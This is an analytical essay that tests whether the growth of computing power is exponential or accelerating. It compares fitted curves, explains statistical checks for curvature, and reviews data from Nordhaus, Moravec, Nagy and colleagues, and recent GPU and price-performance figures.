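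If c is negative, the growth rate falls in equal steps until it drops below zero. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes textbook figures showing that the capacity of DRAM memory chips doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006, then only once between 2006 and 2010. The average growth rate fell from 0.35 to 0.17 a year, and the midpoints of the two periods are six years apart. A parabola with those rates peaks in 2014, after which each new generation of memory chips would hold less than the last. The slowdown was real, but manufacturers have no reason to return to lower capacities.

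### What would produce each curve

The rivals differ in how their growth rates change. In the formulas below, T is the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, τ is the date of a break, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | ln y | Growth rate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | b | Growth rate stays the same |
| Piecewise exponential | a + bt, plus d(t − τ) after τ | b, then b + d | Growth rate jumps at τ |
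| Log-parabola | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | Growth rate rises by equal amounts |
| Double exponential | a + me^(kt) | mke^(kt) | Growth rate rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbola | a − m ln(T − t) | m/(T − t) | Doubling time falls by equal amounts |

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gives a simple model of how these patterns could arise. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that each unit added to W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so that V = e^W. For example, a discovery might double the number of circuits in a given space or halve the computation a task needs. The growth rate of V is then dW/dt, the rate at which people add knowledge. If a constant number of people work at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially.

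The other curves arise when the research effort changes. If the number of researchers jumps once, the result is a piecewise exponential. A rise by the same number every year gives a log-parabola, and a rise by the same percentage every year gives a double exponential. If computers do the research, the effort grows with V and the result is a hyperbola. These results assume that a year of one researcher's work always adds the same amount to W. If discoveries get harder to make, the effort has to rise just to keep growth exponential.

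#### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil reaches the double exponential by a slightly different route in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He first assumes that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth at the rate c₁c₂, so feedback between computing and knowledge does not by itself make growth faster than exponential.

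The bend comes from a further assumption, that the resources N devoted to computing grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to both resources and computing power, dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W,

and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)].

The growth rate of W, and so of V, is always proportional to N. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asks why N should grow independently of knowledge, when knowledge could raise it, for example through a richer economy. If N were proportional to W, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would follow a hyperbola instead of a double exponential. If N rose by a fixed amount each year, W would follow a log-parabola. The choice between the three curves therefore depends on an assumption about budgets, which Kurzweil takes as given.

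His fitted curve also sits badly with that assumption. For calculations per second per $1,000, Kurzweil gives

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

The growth rate of this curve rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, each century. If the growth rate is proportional to resources, then resources spent on computing rose only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. But Kurzweil puts them at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would mean nearly 300 billion dollars a year in 1900, when the industry sold adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Resources must have grown far faster. The model could still hold if each dollar buys less progress than it used to, but that contradicts the derivation's assumption that the growth rate is proportional to resources.

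Kurzweil offers another derivation based on networks. If a network is worth log n to each of its n users, its total value is n log n, and he adds a term of this form to the growth of knowledge: dW/dt = W + W ln W. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solves the same equation and gets W = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential. He then raises the factor (1 + ln W) to other powers, and any power above 1 brings infinity at a finite date. Powers below 1 are just as easy to solve. With a power of ½,

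dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)^½ gives W = exp(t + t²/4),

which is a log-parabola. The parabola thus corresponds to a weaker feedback, in which the growth rate rises with the square root of the logarithm of what people already know. The network argument gives no strong reason to prefer a power of 1 to a power of ½ or 1.1, and these small changes decide whether the curve is a parabola, a double exponential or something that explodes.

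#### Hyperbolas

Even weak feedback can produce a hyperbola. Moravec shows that if dx/dt equals x raised to any power above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date, and that a power closer to 1 only makes that date later. The hyperbola in the worked example corresponds to a power of 1.07.

Growth of this kind can also go undetected for a long time. In the version of the 1999 model that Moravec calls the most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). When computers contribute 1 percent as much as people do, the growth rate is only 1 percent above its original value, a change too small to detect by fitting a curve to noisy data. Yet from that point the model reaches infinity in less than seven of the original doubling times. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore can't rule out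 a later explosion, and an upward bend before computers did much research is not evidence that this mechanism was at work.

Moravec himself thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But the infinity remains even if V grows only as the square of W, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

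Nagy and colleagues derive the hyperbola without any feedback. They suppose that an innovation arrives only when the last of many separate prerequisites is ready. If the prerequisites become ready at more or less independent times, the date of the last one follows one of three standard distributions for extreme values. They also assume that the cost of a technology depends only on the probability F that the innovation has arrived by a given date, that cost falls as F rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Only −ln F, or a multiple of it, meets these conditions. Performance, defined as 1/cost, then follows a hyperbola if the innovation has a latest possible date. Otherwise, it grows exponentially or more slowly, depending on how likely very long delays are.

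This shows that one mechanism can produce all three kinds of growth, but it doesn't explain why computing should have a latest possible date. The infinity is also built in, because cost must reach zero once the innovation is certain. Sandberg argues that an infinity of this sort marks the point where a model stops applying, and that the model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits past growth. That is a fair defence of hyperbolas as descriptions of the past, but it means we can infer from the date T only that the pattern must break before then.

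#### Sudden breaks and chains of S-curves

A piecewise exponential makes sense when one kind of machine replaces another that improved more slowly. Nordhaus's figures look like this, with a doubling time of about 30 years before electronic computers and about 19 months afterwards. Sandberg describes a similar pattern in Robin Hanson's work on the world economy, where three exponential modes fitted better than a hyperbola. The doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

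The weakness of a piecewise exponential is that anyone can improve the fit by adding another break. Nagy and colleagues used a single break and calculated the date that best fit the data. They still expected such a curve to forecast poorly, because a trend that has changed once may change again.

Breaks can be gradual. A single technology often follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and then levelling off as it nears its limits. The standard formula is the logistic equation, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling. The relative growth rate, r(K − X), falls from the start, so a single S-curve never bends upward on a logarithmic scale. Any upward bend in a chain of S-curves comes from the switches between technologies.

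Kurzweil explains the long rise of computing in this way, counting integrated circuits as the fifth technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. A similar succession has occurred within integrated circuits. Rieber notes that clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing as manufacturers moved to multiple cores.

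A chain of S-curves can follow almost any overall curve, depending on how long each technology lasts. Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold before it runs out. If each lasts 20 years, the chain is exponential. If they last about 40, 22, 18 and 15 years, it follows the parabola from the worked example. If the first lasts 40 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many would have to fit into 80 years, and the chain follows a hyperbola. Evidence that technologies replace one another therefore doesn't help us choose between the curves unless it also shows that the replacements are speeding up. Sandberg reports that in 1975 François Meyer and Jacques Vallée described technology as hyperbolic growth built from smaller logistic curves. They expected the hyperbola to end in gradual regulation or catastrophe.

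### When a parabola is the right choice

A parabola is a good way to detect a bend, because any smooth curve on a logarithmic scale looks like a parabola near the middle of the data. The double exponential and the hyperbola both give a positive c when fitted this way. We can therefore test whether growth sped up without first deciding whether budgets, networks or self-improving machines would explain it, and the fit needs only one more constant than a straight line.

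A parabola can approximate Kurzweil's curve closely. One that matches it in 1900, 1950 and 2000 has b = 0.144 and c = 0.00085 in powers of ten, with time measured from 1950. Between 1900 and 2000 the two never differ by more than a factor of about 1.5, while Kurzweil's curve rises by more than 14 powers of ten. With twofold errors in the data, it would be hard to tell them apart. After 2000 they separate, differing by a factor of 8 in 2023 and about 2,900 in 2049. Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with curves that cluster tightly within the historical period and diverge wildly outside it.

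The parabola is a poor choice where the growth rate changed abruptly, as it seems to have around the Second World War. Fitting the periods separately is better, or at least checking whether c stays positive when the data start after the break. If c falls to about zero, the bend in the longer series came from the break and not from steady acceleration.

StatsRef's *Polynomial regression* recommends using a fitted polynomial only to fill gaps between data points, never to extend the series. For computing this is slightly too strict, since all the smooth curves stay close for a short time past the last point. In the worked example, which uses 80 years of data up to 1980, the parabola and the double exponential differ by a factor of two in 1990, 4.5 in 1997 and ten thousand in 2026. A forecaster could ignore the choice between them for only about ten years.

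## Testing whether the curve really bends upward

If growth is exactly exponential but the data contain random errors, a fitted log-parabola will still show some curvature, and c will come out positive about half the time. So a positive c is evidence of faster-than-exponential growth only if it is larger than the errors could easily produce.

The test also needs a strict definition of "exponential". Rieber traces part of the dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil to two uses of the word. Tuomi meant a constant doubling time. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, neither the quarter-MIPS computer he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, nor the 1,000-MIPS computer he later bought for $2,000 could have existed. Those two machines show enormous growth, but two data points can't establish whether the doubling time stayed constant, shortened or lengthened.

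### Curvature and its standard error

The usual test divides c by its standard error, which is how much the estimate would typically vary if the same growth had different random errors. If growth is exponential and there is plenty of data, this ratio will be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time.

The five points from Moravec's figures in the previous section give c = 0.00108 with a standard error of 0.00015, a ratio of 7.3. Fitting three constants to five points leaves two degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold from 2 to 4.3, but the ratio still exceeds it. However, Moravec's summary divides the century at the dates when the pace seemed to change, and the test assumes that the dates were not chosen that way and that the errors are independent.

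A high R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is no substitute for this test. Suppose growth follows a perfect log-parabola, with evenly spaced data and no errors at all, and someone fits a straight line to the logarithms. If the growth rate at the end of the period is a fraction k above the rate at the midpoint, the line has

R² = 15 / (15 + k²).

If the growth rate triples over the period, k is 0.5 and the straight line still accounts for 98 percent of the variation. If the growth rate starts at zero, k is 1 and the line still accounts for 94 percent.

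Judging a trend by eye is also unreliable. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, pointed out that the trend line on a *Physics Today* chart of Intel processors had a doubling time of about 26 months, while the caption gave 18 months. Over 25 years, the shorter doubling time produces about 35 times as much growth.

### Patterns in the residuals

The residuals are the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, measured on the logarithmic scale. If the curve has the right shape, they scatter around zero without a pattern. Otherwise, they form a pattern that depends on how the shape is wrong.

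| Actual growth | Curve fitted | Where the data lie |
|---|---|---|
| Steady upward bend | Straight line | Above the line at both ends, below it in the middle |
| One sudden speed-up | Straight line | Above the line at both ends, below it in the middle |
| One sudden speed-up halfway | Log-parabola | Below the curve at both ends and at the break, above it in between |
| Exponential with persistent errors | Straight line | Long runs on one side, in no fixed order |

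The residuals from a straight line can reveal a bend, but they look much the same for a steady bend and a sudden break. Telling the two apart requires fitting the parabola and examining its residuals. The pattern in the third row also explains why a parabola fitted across a break gives too high a growth rate at the end of the data.

The Durbin–Watson statistic is used to detect long runs of residuals with the same sign. It is roughly 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring residuals, so it is close to 2 when the residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when each one is nearly the same as the last.

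### Errors that persist from year to year

Errors in computing data can persist for several reasons. A good design can keep a family of machines above the trend for years, and a faulty conversion between two speed tests affects every machine rated on the older one. If the early and late machines happen to lie above the trend and those in the middle below it, the result looks just like an upward bend.

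Nagy and colleagues allow for this by letting the correlation between two errors fade with the time between them:

Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ² exp(−|t − t′| / ρ).

Here σ² is the variance of the errors and ρ is the time over which the correlation fades. If ρ were five years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.82 and errors ten years apart a correlation of 0.14. A hundred yearly values would then carry about as much information about the trend as ten independent ones. The standard error from ordinary least squares would be about three times too small, so correcting it would reduce a ratio of 4 to about 1.3.

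The problem is worse if the errors never fade. In a random walk with drift, a lucky year raises the level permanently, and growth continues from there at its usual average rate. Such a series has no true bend, but if you fit a parabola to n yearly values by ordinary least squares, the ratio of c to its reported standard error typically has an absolute value of about 0.75√n, so more data makes a false alarm more likely. For 50 years of data the typical value is about 5, and well over half of such series would pass the usual threshold of 2.

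Real technologies seem to behave somewhat like this. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models them as random walks with drift in which part of each year's shock carries over into the next year's growth. The model matches the size of past forecasting errors only if the carry-over is positive, and it fits best at about 0.63.

A safer test for data of this kind is to use the yearly growth rates instead of the levels and check whether the rates rise over time. In a log-parabola, the growth rate rises by 2c a year. If yearly growth rates scatter independently around their trend with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that yearly rise, estimated from n years of data, is about σ√(12/n³).

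The three-point parabola through Moravec's figures has a growth rate that rises by 0.0043 a year. Suppose that yearly growth rates scatter by 0.3, an invented but not excessive figure for a series in which new machines arrive in jumps. The ratio would then typically reach 2 after about 60 years of data, or about 75 years with a carry-over of 0.63. After 25 years it would be only about 0.5. A bend of the size that Moravec's figures imply could therefore be real and still be undetectable in 25 years of noisy data.

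### Penalties for extra constants

Adding a constant to a curve never makes the best fit worse, so a fair comparison has to charge for each one. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve and its error model. Lower scores are better. BIC penalizes each constant more than AIC does when there are eight or more data points.

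With independent, normally distributed errors, −2 ln L equals n ln(SSE/n) plus a constant, where SSE is the sum of squared residuals. A parabola has one more parameter than a straight line. With 50 data points, it must reduce the SSE by at least 4 percent to get a better AIC and by at least 7.5 percent to get a better BIC. If errors persist from one point to the next, both thresholds are too low, because the parabola can reduce the SSE by fitting a long run of errors. Including the correlation in the likelihood for every curve corrects this.

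The scores are comparable only if every curve describes the same data on the same scale. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) compares linear with exponential growth by fitting the exponential to logarithms and then recalculating R², AIC and BIC on the original scale. This puts both curves on one scale but handicaps the exponential, which was not fitted to minimize errors in the raw numbers. The largest values, usually the newest, also dominate the result. Computing values rise by many powers of ten, so it is better to score every curve on the logarithms.

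### The test on six technologies

Nagy and colleagues published the most careful test of whether the curve bends upward. They used Koh and Magee's data on record-holding machines and devices, which give six series: calculations per second, communication bandwidth, storage density, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each series. That method assumes the trend is straight and the errors are independent, equally large throughout and normally distributed. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that the trend was not straight and the errors were not independent. They replaced the line with a more flexible curve and allowed errors to carry over from one observation to the next, but kept the other two assumptions.

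#### One constant for the shape of growth

The flexible curve comes from the Box–Cox transformation, a standard way of finding a scale on which a trend becomes straight. It replaces y by

(y^λ − 1) / λ,

which turns into ln y as λ approaches zero. If the transformed values rise in a straight line, λ identifies the type of growth.

| λ | Growth that becomes a straight line |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal amounts each year |
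| ½ | A parabola in the raw numbers |
| 0 | Exponential |
| Below 0 | Hyperbola, with infinity at a finite date |

The same family also covers slower growth. *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems* (2025) applies it to the spread of new words and names, where λ is typically ½ and the fastest cases are close to exponential.

On the logarithmic scale, Nagy and colleagues' model is

ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t),

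where α and β are constants and ε(t) is the persistent error. The doubling time then changes by λ ln 2, or 0.693λ, every year. Testing whether growth is exponential means testing whether λ could be zero.

Kurzweil's doubling times illustrate the scale of λ. *SingularityisNear Appendix* gives doubling times of three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year at the time of writing. If we place these at 1900, 1950 and 2000, the doubling time falls by 0.02 years each year, so λ is about −0.03. These figures describe a hyperbola that would reach infinity around 2050, although Kurzweil used them to support a double exponential.

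#### The result and its strength

In all six series, the best value of λ was below zero and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected plain exponential growth, even after allowing for persistent errors. They had removed a 2001 computer from the data after Christopher Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong. This was sensible because points near the end of a series affect its curvature most.

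This is strong evidence, with two reservations. The six series are not independent, because each technology appears twice, once by performance and once by performance per dollar. The model also assumes that errors fade over time. If technologies follow something closer to a random walk, the true uncertainty in λ is larger than the model's estimate, and some of the six rejections might not hold.

Rieber later extended Koh and Magee's MIPS-per-dollar series with newer machines and described the trend as still exponential, but reported no test of curvature. The two findings need not conflict, because a series can bend over a century and still look straight over its last few decades. The calculation above also suggests that a few decades are too short to reveal a mild bend.

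Nagy and colleagues did not fit a log-parabola, but their result has a direct consequence for one. If the growth rate at some date is r, their curve has the same local bend as a parabola with

c = −λr²/2.

A negative λ therefore means a positive c. A parabola fitted to the same six series would very probably have bent upward too, although we can't infer from this how its AIC or BIC would have compared.

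#### No clear winner among the bent curves

Nagy and colleagues then compared their hyperbola with a double exponential and a piecewise exponential, assuming the same kind of persistent error for each. Including the two constants that describe the errors, the plain exponential has four constants, the hyperbola and double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six.

The piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth, while the double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbola in four of the six. But the differences were too small to rank the models, and AIC gave similar results. A likelihood ratio test, used to check whether an improved fit justifies the extra constants, also favoured the piecewise exponential over the plain one in all six series. The standard thresholds for that test are too lenient when the date of the break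 is estimated from the data, so the result for λ is a more reliable reason to reject the exponential.

The hyperbolas imply dates at which performance would become infinite, but Nagy and colleagues judged the errors in these dates much too large for any meaningful timing. The errors are large because a small change in λ, barely detectable in the past data, moves the date by decades. If the doubling time is now D years, the date is D/(0.693|λ|) years away. With a doubling time of 18 months, that is 22 years for λ = −0.10, 43 years for λ = −0.05 and 108 years for λ = −0.02.

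Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, treat the date when a fitted curve reaches infinity only as the latest date by which the pattern must break. Their example is the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Falling fertility broke the pattern long before that date.

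In the exchange that Hanson opened, Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbola to Moravec's list of machines and failed. He gave no figures, so this is only weak evidence against hyperbolas in general, but it agrees with the worked example, in which the hyperbola rose far too fast. Moravec's list includes ordinary machines as well as record-holders, so there is no reason to expect the same curve to fit both sets of data.

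### Steady acceleration or sudden breaks

Whether the curve bends smoothly or breaks matters for forecasting. Under steady acceleration, the growth rate should keep rising, but after a sudden break it should stay at its new level until something else changes.

Nordhaus looked for a break using a Chow test, which checks whether the same trend fits the data before and after a given date. The most likely date was 1944, although the data did not clearly distinguish it from neighbouring years. Nordhaus then fitted a series of connected exponential curves to 235 observations of the cost of computing, allowing the slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The rates below are logarithmic.

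| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 14 months |

The rate before 1945 is smaller than its standard error, so it could be zero. Of the changes in rate, only the speed-ups in 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than their standard errors. Progress slowed in every decade between those years, and Nordhaus left open what caused the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. This pattern fits a parabola poorly, because on a parabola the rate would rise by about the same amount from each row to the next.

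Dropping the period before 1945 tests whether the bend depends on the wartime break. A straight line through the six later rates rises by 0.0045 a year, almost exactly the bend in Moravec's three-point parabola. But the standard error of that rise is 0.0044, so it could easily be zero. This check is crude because it treats the six estimates as independent when they are linked. The post-war figures fit a continuing bend and no bend about equally well, and most of the evidence for curvature in the full series comes from the contrast with the pre-war years.

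#### Is the wartime break real?

The early data are weak. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The break also falls suspiciously close to a change in how Nordhaus measured performance. Until about 1944, he mainly used the time needed for an addition, and after that he used instruction counts and formulas that included memory and other features.

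Neither problem is large enough to create the break. A threefold error changes the level once, while a rate of 0.45 a year cuts the cost 90-fold in ten years. Nordhaus also checked the whole chain of measures by having a modern personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On those two tasks alone, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index, so linking the tests had little effect on total growth. The check can't detect an error in the middle of the series that later errors cancelled, which could still distort the bend.

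#### Gray's three periods

In *What Next?*, the Microsoft computer scientist Jim Gray described the acceleration as three exponentials. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Gray linked the first period to pre-transistor machines, the second to discrete electronic parts, and the third to chips with very large numbers of transistors.

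Gray and Nordhaus agree on a change around 1985 but disagree about the first break. Gray's slow period runs until 1960, so it includes 15 years in which Nordhaus found the cost of computing halving every 18 to 20 months. Gray's first two periods also overlap by five years. Gray seems to have chosen the periods to match changes in components, whereas Nordhaus used a Chow test to search for the break date.

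The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", so they used the fitting procedure to set the date of their single break. They also declined to treat the resulting dates as technological revolutions. That seems right, because fitting a two-piece exponential gives a best break date even when the data curve smoothly.

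Nordhaus's figures show computing growth speeding up around the Second World War. The blog post *moores law over 125 years* (2023) asserts, from a logarithmic chart, that the world wars and the Great Depression made no meaningful difference to the long-term path of computing. A change in slope is easy to miss on such a chart, and Nordhaus's figures contradict the claim for the Second World War. They do not show whether the war caused the speed-up or merely coincided with the arrival of electronic computers.

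### Chip density bends the other way

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tests a narrower quantity, transistors per square millimetre, and reports a different result. It uses the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Burg and Ausubel chose density because a manufacturer can also add transistors by making a larger chip, and chip area had doubled about every eight years.

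The first fit joined two exponentials end to end. Density doubled every 17 months in the first phase and every 33 months from 1973, so the curve bends downward. The fit had serious faults. Neighbouring residuals were strongly correlated, the size of the errors varied over time, and every value since 1999 lay above the curve.

Burg and Ausubel then tried chains of S-curves and compared them by AICc, a version of AIC with a heavier penalty for small samples:

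AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1).

The two exponentials scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six S-curves scored −46. In the fit with six S-curves, density rises at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changes for at least three years.

These scores are evidence against a smooth exponential, but they probably overstate the case for six waves. Six S-curves have 18 constants, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. An algorithm had already searched the data for steep stretches followed by flat ones, and AICc does not correct for that search. The likelihood also treated the errors as independent, so a curve with many waves could score better by following persistent errors. A fairer comparison would have used exponentials with correlated errors, like those of Nagy and colleagues.

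The downward bend matters more to whether growth is faster than exponential. Growth in transistor density slowed after 1973, yet in Nordhaus's figures the cost of computing fell faster after 1985 than in any earlier decade. That speed-up must have come from something other than denser transistors, such as higher clock speeds, better processor designs, cheaper manufacturing or the way the tests measured performance.

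### Signs of a spurious bend

An apparent upward bend deserves suspicion if any of the following is true:

- The curvature falls to about the size of its standard error when the series starts after a known break.
- One or two machines at either end produce most of the bend. Leaving out each end point in turn and refitting will reveal this.
- The bend begins where the speed test, the price index or the source of the data changes. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew at a rate of 0.62 on Nordhaus's index and 0.52 on WorldBench, a test for personal computers. A bend of the size in Moravec's figures takes 23 years to add that much to the growth rate.
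- The mix of machines changes along the way, because poor-value models disappear or because the compilers knew of more machines in later years.
- The standard error assumes independent errors although the residuals form long runs, and the yearly growth rates show no clear rise.
- The data lie below the fitted parabola at both ends and near one date in the middle, the pattern that a sudden break leaves.
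- Someone chose the periods after looking at the chart, and the speed-up disappears when the boundaries move by five years.
- The bend appears in a worldwide total but in none of its parts, which makes it real but temporary.
- Performance per dollar bends upward, but neither speed nor cost shows a matching bend.

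## What the measurements since 2000 show

Moravec's chart ends in 1997 and Nordhaus's index in 2006. Since then, processor clock speeds have almost stopped rising, and performance per dollar has grown more slowly than it did in Nordhaus's index. The total power of AI chips briefly grew faster in 2023, but mostly because of spending.

### Single processors

Clock speed doubled about every 2.4 years between 1981, when the IBM PC ran at 4.77 megahertz, and 2004, when Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz. By 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip had reached 6.2 gigahertz, which gives a doubling time of about 28 years since 2004.

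The obstacle was heat. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance of its circuits, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Each new generation shrank the length of a transistor by about 30 percent, so twice as many fitted into the same area. As long as the voltage fell in step, each transistor's C fell by 30 percent and V² by half, while f could rise by 40 percent. Each transistor then used half as much power, and the chip gave off no more heat than before. By the mid-2000s engineers could barely lower the voltage any further, because transistors leak too much current at low voltages. At a constant voltage, the lower C and the higher f cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before and a chip with twice as many gives off twice as much heat.

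Manufacturers held the clock speed down and put several cores on each chip instead. A program gains from extra cores only if it can divide its work among them. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, N cores speed the program up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95 percent of a program's work can be split among cores, 64 cores run it about 15 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than 20 times as fast. Multiplying the number of cores by the speed of each one therefore overstates the speedup many users got.

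Graphics processing units (GPUs) contain thousands of simple arithmetic units and suit work that can be split almost entirely into parts that run at the same time, such as training AI models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the following doubling times for chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The growth rates are calculated from the doubling times.

| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate |
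|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| Speed, 32-bit | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Speed, 64-bit | 2.05 to 3.79 | 0.34 to 0.18 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 0.21 to 0.20 |
| Release price | 5.03 | 0.14 |
| Power consumption | 15 | 0.05 |

The chips' arithmetic speed grew more than twice as quickly as their memory, so programs that spend their time waiting for data sped up much less than the arithmetic did. Each figure is an average rate, so it can't show whether the pace changed. The 16-bit figure covers a shorter period than the others because Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered fast 16-bit arithmetic only since 2016.

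### Supercomputers

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on LINPACK, in 64-bit arithmetic. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from about 0.375 petaFLOP/s in June 2003 to 223 in June 2013 and 5,240 in June 2023 (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). It grew nearly 600-fold in the first decade and about 23-fold in the second. The growth rate fell from 0.64 to 0.32 per year, and the doubling time rose from 13 months to 26. A log-parabola through the three values has a curvature of −0.016, so it bends downward.

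Growth has since picked up a little, partly because two very large American machines, Aurora and El Capitan, joined the list. The total reached about 13,840 petaFLOP/s in June 2025, a doubling time of 17 months over the previous two years. Growth was still slower than the average for 2003 to 2013.

The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown much faster than that of the Top500, rising 2.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures. The gap exists partly because companies that own the largest AI machines mostly don't submit them to the list, and partly because the list measures 64-bit arithmetic, in which Nvidia's chips have improved least. Rising hardware budgets matter even more, accounting for well over half of the AI machines' growth rate.

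### Performance per dollar

Nvidia's 16-bit speed grew at 0.48 a year and its release prices at 0.14, so speed per dollar grew at about 0.35, a doubling time of two years. This figure is rough because it assumes the two trends cover the same chips.

Epoch AI used a better measure, dividing the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This is equivalent to a growth rate of 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

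Within those three years, performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A log-parabola fitted to the 12 quarterly values has a curvature of 0.19, almost six times its standard error, and a growth rate of 0.9 a year at the end of 2025. Taken at face value, the curvature is strong evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

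The fitted trend reflects a one-time change of chip generation. Blackwell chips accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 and 79 percent of it by the last quarter of 2025. The shift can raise average performance per dollar only until it is complete, and the rise was already slowing. The average improved by 16 percent from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, and by between 2 and 3 percent from the third to the fourth.

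Comparing whole generations over a longer period removes most of this unevenness. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that it is about 37 times as cost-effective. A 37-fold gain over nine years is a growth rate of 0.40, the same as the average for 2023 to 2025. Two chips are too few to rule out a change in the growth rate between 2016 and 2025, but the match suggests the recent surge brought performance per dollar back to its usual trend after a slow period.

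That trend is slower than the one before it. On Nordhaus's index, the cost of computing fell at a rate of 0.61 a year from 1995 to 2006. If progress had kept accelerating as much as it does in Moravec's figures, the rate would have risen to about 0.70 by the early 2020s. The comparison is loose, since Nordhaus's index covers general-purpose computers and performance tests, while Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on specification sheets. But progress has been fastest in AI chips, so any acceleration would be likely to show up there.

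The result still depends on the unit of performance. Epoch AI's price-performance series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and on that measure the GB300 gives 32 percent more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. Epoch's sales database counts only 8-bit operations and lists the same speed for both chips. At the database's prices of $43,000 for the GB300 and $37,000 for the GB200, the newer chip gives 14 percent less performance per dollar. The GB300's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is worth paying for only if an AI model still works well at such low precision.

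#### The memory shortage of 2026

The price-performance series stops just before memory became much more expensive. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025. It also reports that demand exceeded supply and prices spiked in early 2026.

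*Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimated that memory's share of spending on AI chip components had already risen from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. At that share, a doubling of memory prices makes the components 63 percent more expensive. If performance per dollar normally grows at 0.40 a year, the increase cancels about 15 months of progress for a company such as Google, which buys its chips at close to cost. Nvidia's customers also pay a large margin. If components made up a third of the selling price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by 21 percent, cancelling about six months of progress.

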